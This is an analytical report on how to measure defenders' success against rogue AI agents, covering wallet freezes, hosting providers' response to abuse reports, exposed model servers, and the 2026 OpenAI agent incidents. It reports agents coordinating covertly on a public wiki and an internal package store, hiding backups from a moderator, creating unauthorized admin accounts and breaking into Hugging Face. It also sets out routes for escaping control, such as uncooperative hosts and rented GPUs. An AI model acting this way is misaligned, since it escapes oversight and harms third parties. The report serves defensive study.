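The median time to freeze is four hours, and the issuer catches $9,400 of $20,000, or 47%. The fastest freeze catches nothing, and the slowest catches everything. By the next quarter, the median has fallen to one hour and no freeze takes longer, but agents have learned to empty wallets in minutes, so the issuer catches only $1,000 of another $20,000, or 5%.

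Deposits that arrive between discovery and the freeze belong in the total, since the issuer had a chance to catch them too. Wallets that empty before anyone freezes them count as zero. An issuer has little reason to blacklist an empty address, but leaving these wallets out would overstate its success. Wu and colleagues found that 7.3% of USDT addresses and 18.7% of USDC addresses blacklisted on Ethereum were already empty when issuers blacklisted them, and a count of frozen wallets would include these as successes.

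A few large wallets can also heavily affect the result. In the example, issuers caught an average of 63% of the money per wallet but only 47% of the total, because they missed the largest wallet. Publishing both figures would show whether issuers were catching small balances and missing large ones.

The starting balance has to be the wallet's balance at discovery. BlockSec studied 151 addresses that Tether froze in June 2025 and found that they held $86 million and had received $808 million over their lifetimes. The first figure is 11% of the second, but much of the rest may have left before any defender knew about the wallets. The $808 million also counts some money twice, because many of the addresses had paid one another. CryptoSlate's *Did Tether just freeze $72M in USDT* describes a single address that received 120.2 million USDT, of which Tether reportedly froze about 72 million. That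 is 60%, if the whole sum was there when Tether learned of the address.

Outsiders can do most of this calculation. The blockchain records every balance and the exact time each freeze took effect, but not when a defender first recognized the wallet. If issuers published that date for each freeze, anyone could work out the share caught.

The Binance theft shows how the measure works on a large scale. On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.43 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange in under four hours. *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) reconstructs the response, and EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026) quotes a similar figure for the frozen funds from the tracing company TRM Labs. The largest USDT freeze that Whale Alert (2026) recorded that evening covered 971 million tokens and took effect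 57 minutes after the theft began.

品傳媒's *Elliptic追蹤幣安駭款* (2026) summarized a fuller breakdown by the tracing company Elliptic. Stablecoins made up about $3.46 billion of the stolen assets. The thieves exchanged $786 million of them before the freezes, leaving about 77% that the issuers could still freeze. Circle froze all of the roughly $823 million in USDC. Evidently it can act within the hour, so its delays in earlier thefts probably came from deciding whether to freeze the funds, not from the technology.

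But stablecoins were only 54% of the stolen assets, and companies and authorities had frozen or seized about 44% of the total by November 2. Any trend in the share caught should therefore be reported with the fraction of the money that an issuer could freeze at all. If agents moved their savings into bitcoin, issuers might catch 90% of the stablecoins they found but a shrinking share of the agents' money. The Binance thieves did move assets into bitcoin, and Elliptic had traced about $175 million of them there by November 7, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026).

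Exchanges can still refuse such money when someone tries to sell it. They would have many chances to do so, because Wu and colleagues found that wallets later blacklisted by issuers had sent $309 million to deposit addresses at mainstream exchanges. That was under 8% of the wallets' total outflow, though most of the rest went to unlabeled addresses. The agent keeps the money when a deposit is refused, so defenders should record refusals separately from freezes.

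The number of wallets would not be a useful measure. The Binance thieves spread the money over about 12,000 wallets in less than four days, or about one new wallet every 25 seconds. Elliptic saw no evidence that AI agents were making the decisions and attributed the pattern to ordinary scripts. Since a new wallet costs almost nothing, a rising count may mean only that somebody has split the same money into smaller amounts.

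### Agents that pay for their own servers

In early 2026 the developer Sigil Wen released Automaton, a free template for an AI agent with its own wallet, as part of a project called Conway. The agent pays in stablecoins for servers, domain names and the use of a language model, without a person approving each purchase. According to Bankless, the program checks its balance regularly, spends less when money runs low and stops when the balance reaches zero. People launched these agents openly, so they are not rogue, but their purchases are useful examples of payments a stablecoin issuer could block.

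| How the agent's costs are paid | Who could stop the payment |
|---|---|
| Stablecoins in the agent's wallet | The issuer, by freezing them, or the seller, by refusing them |
| Credit already bought from a seller | The seller |
| Bitcoin or ether | The seller, or an exchange if the agent needs to convert the coins |
| A person's payment card | The card company, the seller or the cardholder |

Freezing the wallet would block further purchases, but the agent could keep using what it had already paid for. If it had paid for a month's server rental the day before, the server could run for another month, and defenders who recorded the freeze as the end of the agent would be four weeks early. Under the definitions used here, a freeze is a takedown of the frozen balance. The server and any other money in the wallet are separate footholds with their own end dates.

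An issuer could also freeze the address where a server company collects its payments. This would cut off all of the company's customers who pay in that token, which is hard to justify if most of them are legitimate. Asking the company to close one agent's server would be far more precise, but a decentralized computing network may have no company to ask. An issuer also can't stop an agent from earning coins the issuer doesn't control, for example by mining them. An agent in training at an Alibaba-affiliated laboratory tried to do this, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

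The claim that these agents support themselves needs checking. Conway Research describes an automaton as an agent that needs no human operator and stops existing if it cannot pay. The same page has a note from Wen about buying more servers for the agents. In an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said that thousands of automatons were running, and that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time and had maxed out his personal credit cards. He based the figure of thousands on the programs repeatedly contacting GitHub, a code-hosting site, for updates, which shows that copies were running but not who was paying for them.

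To check the claim for a single agent, an auditor would separate outside customers' payments into its wallet from money its owner or Conway put in, then compare the customers' payments with the full cost of its servers and model use. The blockchain shows the transfers but not who controls each address, so a deposit from a maker's second wallet could look like a sale. The auditor would also need the server company's bills, because credits bought with a person's card never pass through the agent's wallet. Wen was paying for servers by card, so no stablecoin issuer could have stopped them.

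## How much of the computing power comes through providers who act on reports?

A server company can stop an agent that no stablecoin issuer can reach, but not every company will. Some disconnect a reported server the same day, some pass the complaint to the customer, and some advertise that they ignore complaints. The cooperative share is the fraction of rogue agents' computing power that comes through companies that act on reports.

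### Judging a provider by its record

A cooperative provider is one that acts on a valid abuse report within a stated time, where acting means carrying out a takedown. A report might count as valid if it identifies the server, includes evidence that staff can check, and reaches the address the provider publishes for complaints. A provider might qualify as cooperative if it acted within 72 hours on at least 90% of the valid reports it received in the past six months.

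Forwarding a complaint to the client doesn't take anything down, and it can be worse than ignoring the complaint. In its registry entry, reproduced in Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead*, the Moldovan company PQ.Hosting told people that emails to its abuse address would go directly to the client "for handling". If the client is a rogue agent, it learns from the email that someone has found it.

Official definitions of "bulletproof" hosts tend to depend on what the company knows. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, describes them as companies that knowingly market and lease their infrastructure to cybercriminals. That definition makes sense for sanctions, but a host that never reads its abuse mailbox leaves a rogue agent running just as long as one that knowingly serves criminals. Some hosts described in the guidance demand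 onerous paperwork before considering a takedown. Others, according to Recorded Future, answer selectively so they can deny complicity. Both kinds could point to complaints they had resolved, but a response rate would also count the ones they had not.

A good reputation doesn't show that a provider will act on reports about AI agents, because a company that removes phishing pages within an hour may never have handled such a report. Such providers belong in a separate "untested" category, which for now probably includes most of the industry.

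A cutoff can also make small changes look large. Suppose agents get 50% of their computing power from provider A, which acts in time on 95% of reports, 30% from provider B, which acts on 60%, and 20% from provider C, which acts on none. Only A meets the 90% cutoff, so the cooperative share is 50%. If A's rate falls to 89%, the share drops to zero, although agents at A face almost the same risk. Weighting each provider's computing power by its response rate gives 65.5% before the change and 62.5% after. Publishing the weighted figure next to the cooperative share would show when a jump comes from the cutoff.

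The share should count computing power instead of servers, because a machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs) can do far more than a cheap virtual server. If an agent's program runs on a laptop but its model runs in a developer's data center, its computing should therefore be counted at the developer, where nearly all of it happens.

### What happens when the mix changes

Suppose servers last one day at cooperative providers and 30 days everywhere else, and agents start ten new servers of equal size each day. At first, agents start nine of the ten at cooperative providers, but later they start only six there.

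| | 90% of new servers at cooperative providers | 60% of new servers at cooperative providers |
|---|---|---|
| Average lifetime | 3.9 days | 12.6 days |
| Median lifetime | 1 day | 1 day |
| Servers running at any moment | 39 | 126 |
| Share of running servers at other providers | 77% | 95% |

The average lifetime more than triples, even though no provider has become slower. The median doesn't change, because more than half of the servers still last one day, so an industry that published only medians would miss the increase.

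Even in the better case, about 77% of the servers running at any moment are at the other providers. These providers receive only one new server in ten, but each stays 30 times as long, so servers accumulate there. Cooperative providers therefore have 90% of new servers but 23% of running ones. Anyone who publishes the cooperative share has to say which of the two they mean, because the share of running servers shows where the agents' computing power is now, while the share of new servers shows where it is heading.

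A shift like this can turn a shrinking population into a growing one. If takedown takes one day at cooperative providers and 30 days elsewhere, and everything else matches the starting case of the earlier worked example, the reproduction number R is 0.9 when 90% of new servers are at cooperative providers and 1.3 when 60% are. R rises above 1 when that share falls below about 83%.

The share of new servers that come from cooperative providers can also give an earlier warning than takedown times. If the mix changes overnight, that share drops the next day. But for the following month, defenders remove six new servers from cooperative providers and one old server from elsewhere each day, with an average lifetime of 5.1 days. The average reaches 12.6 days only when the extra long-lived servers start reaching 30 days. The share of servers still running after seven days would reveal the change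 sooner than the average does, about a week after it happened.

Agents may also switch hosts long before any provider changes its policies. An agent that loses three servers at one company and none at another has a reason to prefer the second. The operators of Lumma Stealer made a similar move after their takedown. Governments are trying to push the other way, and CISA hopes that filtering traffic from bulletproof hosts will make those hosts less useful and force criminals to rent from companies that respond to complaints. If that worked, the share of computing power from cooperative providers would rise, possibly before anyone saw a fall in crime.

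### Six sources of computing power

| Source | Who can act on a report | What traces it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Large clouds and model developers | The company itself | Bills, customer details, records of requests to models |
| Small hosting companies | The company, or the larger firm it rents from | Bills and customer details, often with few staff to check them |
| Hosts that ignore complaints | The companies that connect them to the internet, or police | Network addresses and traffic; customer records only after a seizure |
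| Hijacked or exposed model servers | The owner, sometimes the owner's internet provider | Extra load on the machine, and the agent's requests if anyone reads them |
| Decentralized computing networks | The owner of each machine, sometimes the network's developers | Public payments, though the program itself may be hidden |
| The agent's or an accomplice's own hardware | Police, or whoever controls the building | Purchases and electricity use, but little on the network |

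In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) used published research and 14 expert interviews to study what outsiders could see of an AI system operating beyond human control. When an agent rents its model, the supplier can log every request, and a network operator can see the connections. When an agent runs an open-weight model on local hardware, the traces visible from outside are "close to zero". One interviewee said that such an agent on a home computer looks the same as a person using that computer.

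A cloud company's bills and logs are the most informative evidence in the table, but outsiders can rarely see them, and some model suppliers let business customers turn off request logging. Public clues such as network addresses reveal less about the agent but help identify its host. For example, they can show what share of AI agents' edits to a public wiki came from Microsoft's Azure cloud.

### Hosts that ignore complaints

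CISA notes that bulletproof hosts increasingly resell servers leased or stolen from ordinary hosts, data centers and cloud companies, which may not know it is happening. A rogue agent's server could be in a cooperative company's building while all the complaints go to a reseller that deletes them. Defenders who get no answer from the reseller can try the data center, and then the company that connects it to the internet. It seems fair to count a server as cooperative if any company in that chain ends the agent's use of it in time.

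Companies that supply hosting providers can affect many of them at once. Recorded Future (2025) found that one German firm, aurologic, provided connections and data-center services to many high-risk networks. But cutting off a whole network may also cut off legitimate customers, and CISA warns that criminals often spread their servers thinly across many networks. CISA suggests that internet providers consider blocking a host's malicious addresses for a fixed period, such as 90 days, then asking for confirmation that the abusive customers have gone, and repeating the block if nothing has changed.

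A host's record is of little use if the host can escape it by changing its name. According to CISA, a bulletproof host can take just two to five business days to get a new network number, which identifies its network to the rest of the internet, and can then move its old addresses over. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian host, on July 1, 2025. Aeza had allegedly hosted Lumma, among other criminal services. By November, according to The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support*, officials said that Aeza had rebranded and built new infrastructure with no visible connection to the old. The US and Britain then sanctioned Hypercore, a British-registered company they described as a front for Aeza.

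Stark Industries, a hosting provider that the European Union accused of enabling Russian cyberattacks, started moving before the EU sanctioned it. The dates below come from Recorded Future, the internet traffic monitor GreyNoise, and KrebsOnSecurity (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 13, 2025 | Stark transfers most of a group of address blocks to UFO Hosting, a Russian company |
| May 8 | Radio Free Europe reports, from a leaked document, that sanctions are coming |
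| May 20 | The EU sanctions Stark and the two brothers behind it |
| May 29 | Stark's parent company, PQ.Hosting, announces that its services have moved to THE.Hosting, run by a Dutch company called WorkTitans |
| June 24 | WorkTitans has its own new network number |
| August to November | Malicious activity moves from the old network number to the new one |
| May 18, 2026 | Dutch investigators arrest two men and seize more than 800 servers |

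Recorded Future judged the sanctions "largely ineffective", and the seizure came almost a year after the sanctions began. One of the two men arrested was the founder of MIRhosting, the Dutch company that connected WorkTitans to the internet. He told KrebsOnSecurity that the move to THE.Hosting was not meant to evade sanctions and that the hardware and customers had changed hands beforehand. The investigation was still open in June, according to The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe*.

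A list of hosts kept by company name would have shown Stark disappearing in the spring of 2025 and an untested Dutch company taking its place. To prevent this, a new host should inherit an old one's record if there is good evidence that they are the same business. Recorded Future had such evidence, because IP address blocks had passed from one company to the next and the same personal email address appeared in the registry records of several of them.

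The case also shows why defenders need to keep proof that they sent a report, since a server left running counts against a host only if someone reported it to the host. MIRhosting said it had received no complaints or abuse reports about misuse of its network before the press coverage. If that is correct, nobody had tested whether it would act on one.

### Exposed model servers

Many organizations now run language models on their own machines, and some leave those machines open to the internet by mistake. Ollama, a popular program for running these models, doesn't require a password by default, so anyone who can reach an exposed server can use its model for free. In *LLMjacking evolved*, a report from the security firm Sysdig, Michael Clark (2026) cites independent researchers who counted about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in more than 130 countries.

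People are already using exposed servers to run agents. On June 12, 2026, Sysdig saw someone connect an automated hacking tool to one and use it for the tool's reasoning for about eight and a half hours. The tool connected again two days later for another six and a half hours. All its targets were practice systems, so its developer seemed to be testing it. Between March and May, Zenity Labs, another security group, saw three operators use its decoy servers to supply the models for agents. One of them had aimed an agent at a real French auction site before Zenity blocked it.

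These cases show that an agent can use this supply of computing power, but they aren't evidence that rogue agents have found it, because people were directing the agents. An agent that uses a model on an exposed server doesn't have to copy one anywhere, so the shortage of suitable machines that Palisade Research described matters less, although the agent's own program still needs somewhere to run.

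The figure of 175,000 servers counts programs that respond to requests from the internet, so it shouldn't be taken as the number that could run capable agents. A server with a small model on an old machine counts as much as one with eight modern GPUs. Three of the models that the hacking tool requested had between four and eight billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), which is small by current standards. A count by GPU memory and installed models would be far more useful for estimating the cooperative share.

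Each of these servers has its own owner, so contacting a few companies would not close them all. As Clark points out, an owner who has left a server exposed is usually not watching it. An owner who did look would see extra load and an open connection, which could easily pass for ordinary use. Taking down one server at a time would also achieve little, because the agent's program and saved files are elsewhere and it can switch to another exposed server. A safer default setting in the software would help more, at least for new installations.

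Owners who do look at the requests can learn a lot about the agents sending them. According to Zenity Labs, these servers keep no memory between requests, so an agent has to send its full instructions, conversation and list of tools every time. That is how both companies could describe the agents in such detail. A few hundred decoys among the exposed servers could therefore give a rough estimate of how many agents use this source, which nobody has for most of the other sources.

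### Agents in protected hardware

On a decentralized computing network, people rent out spare machines for cryptocurrency, and there may be no central company that approves customers. Some of these machines have protected hardware, called a trusted execution environment, which hides a program and its keys even from the owner. The owner can still turn the machine off, but has no easy way to tell whether it is running a rogue agent.

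*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studied Spore.fun, a public experiment that put AI agents on such a network. The team behind the network, Phala, launched it in December 2024. Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted it on X, and paid for its computing from the proceeds. An agent whose token reached a total value of $500,000 could create offspring with slightly altered settings. An agent that missed the target within a set time, such as 14 days, was supposed to delete itself.

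The original agent had two offspring, which had six between them. Those six had four offspring in total, and those four had one. The average number of offspring per agent was therefore 2, 3, 0.67 and 0.25 over four generations. By May 18, 2025, only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

No defender took these agents down. Hu and Rong say the population stopped growing because of outside pressures. Automated traders, for example, bought up new tokens the moment they appeared and left little for genuine buyers. The developers had to rewrite the launch process to protect later agents, so the agents weren't really sustaining themselves. Their growth also depended on a brief enthusiasm for speculative tokens, so it is a poor guide to how an agent with a steadier income would do.

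The agents' hardware made them look more independent than they were. X limits how often an account can post, can suspend automated accounts, and requires a verified phone number for accounts that use its programming interface. The developers had also kept a kill switch. Rogue agents would presumably lack the kill switch, but those that needed customers or publicity would still depend on platforms. A rogue agent that only computed and moved cryptocurrency would have fewer such weak points, and the people renting out the machines might never hear about it.

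### Is access to the best models a chokepoint?

Some specialists think an agent's access to a model matters more than where it can find a machine. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that frontier models, the most capable ones available, need at least eight to 16 GPUs, and that some designs need 72 or more. Only a few companies run hardware like that at scale, so an agent that depends on a frontier model has to send its requests to one of them. The director called monitoring traffic to those companies "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

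If that is right, the most capable agents get nearly all their computing power through a few large companies that could act on a report. An agent could move its program to a bulletproof host or a laptop and still lose access to its model if the supplier closed its account. Interviewees expected this dependence to grow because demand from AI companies has raised the price of hardware. One said the cost of computer memory had tripled between 2024 and early 2026.

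The supplier still has to know which customer to cut off. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that so many legitimate programs now send requests to AI companies that only unusual volume or timing stands out. An agent can also use someone else's account. Clark describes a black market that had resold billions of stolen tokens (units of model use) by 2025. The provider would probably act within hours of a report in such cases, but the first person to notice may be a customer with an unexpected bill. Getting more of the computing power from cooperative providers therefore shortens the time from discovery to takedown, but not the time to discovery.

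Open-weight models are a bigger problem for the chokepoint argument, because an agent with its own copy of a model doesn't send requests to the developer. An agent may not need a very smart model to keep running, although one of the interviewees dismissed models that run on consumer hardware costing under $5,000 as "really not that smart". Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in Palisade Research's experiment, and its 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a single data-center GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

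Larger models need more hardware, but an agent could rent that too. A machine with eight of those GPUs has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, and some sellers rent out such machines with little or no identity check. A model with ten trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 16 of these machines, and in practice a few more for working memory. An ordinary data-center network could connect them. If the model passed about 32 kilobytes between machines for each token, a link carrying one gigabyte a second could handle about 30,000 tokens a second.

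An agent that rents GPUs to run an open-weight model is beyond the control of the model's developer, but it still depends on the company that owns the GPUs. That company can also act on a report, though it knows less than a developer would about what its customer is doing, and there are many more such companies than frontier developers. Renting 16 large machines at once would attract more attention than renting one.

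Some people think agents could avoid the rental companies as well, by paying accomplices to buy GPUs in shops, setting up sham startups, or using data centers that do little to check their customers. If the agents split into dozens of separate groups, police who found one might learn nothing about the rest. But the people who make this argument don't necessarily expect rogue agents to obtain more than a small fraction of the world's GPUs.

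The chokepoint is therefore strong for agents that need the best models, but it weakens for other agents each time an open-weight model becomes good enough for their tasks. Every few months, researchers could track this by finding the smallest machine on which an open-weight model can pass a fixed test of self-copying.

### Why the share is so hard to observe

Providers that act on reports are also the most likely to keep and share records. Suppose agents start 100 new servers, 90 of them at cooperative providers. Those providers record 80% of the servers they host, and outside researchers find 10% of the other 10. The records then show 72 servers at cooperative providers and one elsewhere, which puts the cooperative share at 99% when it is actually 90%.

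Now suppose the true share falls to 60%. The records would include 48 servers at cooperative providers and four at the others, for a recorded share of 92%. The recorded share has fallen by only about six percentage points, while the true share has fallen by 30. Worse, the total number of recorded servers has dropped from 73 to 52, so the problem appears to be getting smaller, even though the same shift in the earlier example more than tripled the number of servers running.

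Even cooperative companies may not volunteer what they know. One specialist in open-source intelligence told Bollinger and colleagues that voluntary sharing of data on AI safety was "deeply unlikely", because of companies' incentives and mistrust between institutions, and saw regulation as the only realistic answer. Hosts that ignore complaints won't answer a survey either, but police can get their records by seizing their servers. If investigators searched seized servers for rogue agents and published the number they found, even when it was zero, they would provide rare direct evidence about providers that report nothing.

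In the meantime, defenders can publish the cooperative providers' share as a range. Suppose that last year they traced 75% of the agents' known computing power to cooperative providers and 10% to others, and could not identify the source of the remaining 15%. The cooperative share was then between 75% and 90%. This year the figures are 50%, 20% and 30%, so the share is between 50% and 80%. It has probably fallen, but the ranges overlap, so it may not have, and the unidentified part has doubled. The range covers only computing power that somebody has noticed, and estimating the rest requires other methods.

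## What do the agent incidents of 2026 show on these measures?

In the two best-documented agent incidents of 2026, the agents ran on OpenAI's machines. In one, they used a German wiki as a message board. In the other, they used the company's internal software store the same way, and some went on to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI started these agents and could stop them, so the cases show how long agents can keep using places on other people's systems, not how a self-sustaining population behaves. Nobody can calculate a reproduction number from them either, because the new agents came from OpenAI's scheduled training and test runs, not from earlier footholds.

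A third case, the hacking tool ARTEX, involves thousands of servers outside any AI developer's control, but people set those servers up.

### DSEWiki

DSEWiki, a German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit, had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. On September 4, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues reported in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used the wiki to share answers to web-research tasks. Willison (2026) summarized most of the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, and tbreak adds the date of the first successful write.

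| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 11 | Agents make their first attempts to edit wikis |
| May 24 | Agents begin writing to DSEWiki |
| June 2 | A moderator notices the posts and cleans them up as spam |
| June 16 | A surge begins, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| June 19 | Agents notice that the moderator is deleting pages and make backup copies |
| June 22 | Activity drops to almost nothing |
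| July 1–2 | A last burst of edits appears, on a different topic |

The time to discovery was nine days if the moderator's cleanup counts as discovery. The moderator had recognized the pages as spam but not as the work of a large group of AI agents. This hardly matters for deleting pages, but someone who thinks they are dealing with spam has no reason to contact an AI company. Agents kept using the wiki after June 2, for another 20 days if their use ended on June 22 or 30 days if it ended on July 2.

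Fortune (2026) says the agents used the wiki for roughly two months. That is about right counting from the first attempts on May 11 (52 days), but only 39 days passed between the first successful write and the last burst. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) gives the start date as spring 2024, which would make the same case two years long.

The moderator deleted individual pages, which left every agent free to write another. During the surge, a new edit arrived about every 47 seconds on average, faster than a volunteer can keep up with by hand. The agents also worked out that the moderator was going through the pages in alphabetical order, and gave their backups names that would come last. Because the backups existed before the moderator deleted the originals, the reappearance interval was close to zero.

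Counting each page as a foothold would therefore show a moderator removing many footholds, perhaps quite fast, while counting the whole wiki as one foothold would show no takedown until June 22 at the earliest. The second count is a much better measure of whether defenders were gaining, because the agents could carry on as long as any page survived.

The drop on June 22 may not have been caused by a takedown. It followed visits to the wiki from OpenAI's network addresses, and the researchers at collusion.wiki believe the company had found the message board. Willison also presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down. But Reuters, which he quotes, reported in September that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", which sounds later than June. Both accounts could be true if the staff running the experiment saw the wiki in June and senior people heard about it later in the summer.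 The run might also have finished on its own.

If OpenAI did stop the run, that one action ended nearly all the activity at once, after almost three weeks of deletions had failed to end it. If the agents had been self-sustaining, defenders might have had no option except deleting pages one by one.

The burst on July 1 came nine days after the drop. Its new topic suggests a new set of tasks, so under the linking rules used here it is safer to record it as a new case with the same operator than as a reappearance of the same agents. Willison raises the possibility that the model had learned in training which wiki to use, so later agents didn't have to find it. If he is right, that information was in the model's weights, and deleting pages or ending one run would not have removed it.

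The researchers published their data, and Willison turned it into a searchable database. With each page's creation and deletion times, an analyst could draw a survival curve and see whether the backups outlasted the originals.

### Counting edits and tracing them

Published counts of the agents' edits differ, mostly because they cover different things. The figure of about 18,000 is for posts. It probably includes some outside DSEWiki because the agents used several sites, but several news stories attribute all of them to that wiki. ICTbusiness reports nearly 17,000 agent edits on DSEWiki. Reuters reported "more than 15,000", which is a minimum and therefore consistent with 17,000.

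None of these is a count of agents. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports 3,700 distinct names that the agents gave themselves. An agent can easily make up a name, so one agent could have used several, and two agents could have picked the same one.

About 98.5% of the edits on DSEWiki came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses heavily. The remaining edits, roughly 250, came from other addresses, including some belonging to Amazon's cloud, the hosting company DigitalOcean and Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from.

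This is about as close as any agent incident has come to a measured cooperative share, but it is a share of edits, not of computing power. An address shows where a request entered the internet, which may not be where the model was running. It also doesn't show whether Microsoft would have acted on a report. But the wiki's own records linked almost all of the activity to that one company, so a report to Microsoft could have covered nearly everything the moderator was deleting by hand.

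### Sites that volunteers found later

The September report prompted a search for more agent activity. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, mostly in small amounts and much of it unconfirmed. A news story carried by Euronext reported that Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer, had found traces on at least ten sites, and that Von Arx's group had counted credible finds on 23 previously unreported sites. Von Arx said, "We have no idea how much is out there," and these counts can't be added together because the lists may overlap.

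The number of known sites went from one cluster of wikis to more than 20 within about a week. We can infer from this that people had started looking, but very little about what agents were doing that week. Von Arx and her colleagues found DSEWiki because they went looking for agents on the open internet after the Hugging Face break-in. They published 103 days after the first successful write, when the agents had been gone for two months.

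Few of these sites can have a time to takedown. If the agents stopped using a site before anyone noticed them, its owner can delete the leftover messages, but the agents' use of it has already ended. Such a site belongs in the records as a foothold that ended without a takedown, because leaving it out would hide that nobody noticed the agents while they were using it.

Site owners were also slow to hear from OpenAI, which could have told them the most. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, said that the company had not been in touch. If OpenAI searched its logs for every outside site its agents had written to, it could give each owner the first and last dates of use, which the owners may no longer be able to work out themselves.

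### The first message board inside OpenAI

The other OpenAI case has much more precise dates, because OpenAI published a technical report with a table of events, many timed to the minute. The company ran its agents in sealed-off environments and supplied them with software packages through a program called Artifactory. On May 12, an agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found the note and left their own, and the notes grew into a message board. OpenAI took that copy of Artifactory offline on July 5.

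| Clock starts | Days until July 5 |
|---|---|
| First message (May 12) | 54 |
| An internal team sees message-board activity (May 26) | 40 |
| A security monitoring tool raises an alert (June 27) | 8 |
| Responders open a security incident (July 5) | Less than 1 |

The internal team recognized the board first, so the time to takedown was 40 days. OpenAI's security staff could truthfully have reported eight days, or even a same-day takedown.

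The long gap had more to do with people than with technology. For almost six weeks, someone at the company knew about the foothold, but nobody with the authority to end it understood what it was. The team that saw the board in May was evidently not the team that handles intrusions. In June, responders traced the alert to an evaluation (a test of a model's abilities) that was using Artifactory as an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Even in early July, according to OpenAI, the board's existence and importance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for detection and response.

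The 40-day figure depends on OpenAI's own reconstruction. According to Redwood Research, its chief scientist and two METR staff members spent six days at OpenAI's offices for an independent investigation, but they concentrated on July 7–13 and excluded the earlier incidents. OpenAI had little reason to make itself look slower than it was, so 40 days seems more likely to be too low than too high.

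The agents' own activity finally led to the takedown. They used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4, and the people repairing it found an unauthorized administrator account. DSEWiki went quiet six days after its surge began. Both cases fit the skeptics' argument that a bigger operation leaves more traces and gets caught sooner. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and agents that kept their traffic low might have lasted longer in both places.

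### The board that came back

OpenAI closed the routes the agents had used, had a rebuilt Artifactory running by the early hours of July 6, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. On July 8, agents started a second message board in the rebuilt system, storing their messages differently.

The reappearance interval was three days from the takedown, but only one day from when OpenAI resumed the evaluations. The shorter figure is a better guide to how quickly the agents could rebuild, because the evaluations were paused for most of the other two days. If OpenAI had waited a month to resume, the interval from the takedown would have been about a month, even though the agents could rebuild just as quickly. With agents that run on their own, there would be no such pause to subtract.

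This return is easy to observe but hard to classify. The agents behind the new board ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. The model quite possibly learned during training that looking for such a board was useful. If so, removing the first board did not remove the model's tendency to look for one.

The seven-day cutoff suggested earlier, which reopens a takedown if the agent returns to the same machine within seven days, gives yet another result. If the rebuilt Artifactory counts as the same machine, the July 5 takedown was never finished, and the time to takedown is 55 days, from May 26 to July 20. If it counts as a new machine, there were two takedowns with a reappearance in between. Either reading is defensible, but an organization that switched between them from one report to the next could make its record look far better or worse.

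### The Hugging Face break-in

Agents reached the public internet on July 8, a few minutes after midnight UTC. They first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems on July 11 and stayed active there until July 13. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19, and responders contained the activity on July 20.

| | First board | Second board and break-in |
|---|---|---|
| First use to discovery | 14 days | 11 days |
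| Discovery to takedown | 40 days | 1 day |
| Total time in use | 54 days | 12 days |

OpenAI's time to takedown fell from 40 days to one. The total time in use fell by much less, because discovery was only three days faster. The more serious harm happened in the shorter episode. The agents got into Hugging Face about three days after reaching the internet and finished there six days before the alert, so containing everything the minute the alert came in would not have helped Hugging Face.

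The agents gained administrator-level access across several groups of machines less than 13 hours after running their first commands on a Hugging Face server. A defender would have had to find and stop them within hours to limit their access, so neither one day nor 12 days is a good result for this kind of attack.

The one-day figure is also measured from OpenAI's own discovery. Hugging Face had noticed an intrusion earlier and announced it on July 16. If discovery by any defender counts, the time to takedown was at least four days. It may have been longer, because OpenAI's table of events doesn't include when Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies connected their investigations on July 20, after OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files.

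The episode ended in several steps, which a single end date obscures. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation five and a half hours after the alert. In the first hours of July 20, its responders disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and shut down six groups of programs. These actions count as one takedown or 339, depending on the unit. If counted as 339, they would dominate a median calculated across several incidents.

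OpenAI had reported all work with that family of models shut down by July 23, but then found one more version still running with little traffic and shut it down on July 29. Although the company owned the machines and was looking for its own models, it took six more days to find and shut down the last one. Defenders searching other people's networks should expect to miss more.

The case also weakens what looked like the best evidence for linking a new foothold to an old one, the reuse of a secret key. On July 19, newly arrived agents running a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in storage any agent could read, and used them to regain administrator access. METR (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents using the July message board, where passwords also circulated. When agents share secrets this freely, defenders need to find out who had access to a key before they treat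 it as proof of identity.

In both episodes, practically all of the agents' computing power came from OpenAI, which could switch it off. OpenAI decided not to act on an alert in June, but acted within hours of one in July. It would have failed a test of acting within 72 hours in June and passed it in July. A high cooperative share therefore doesn't guarantee a fast takedown if the company doesn't recognize what it has found.

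### ARTEX

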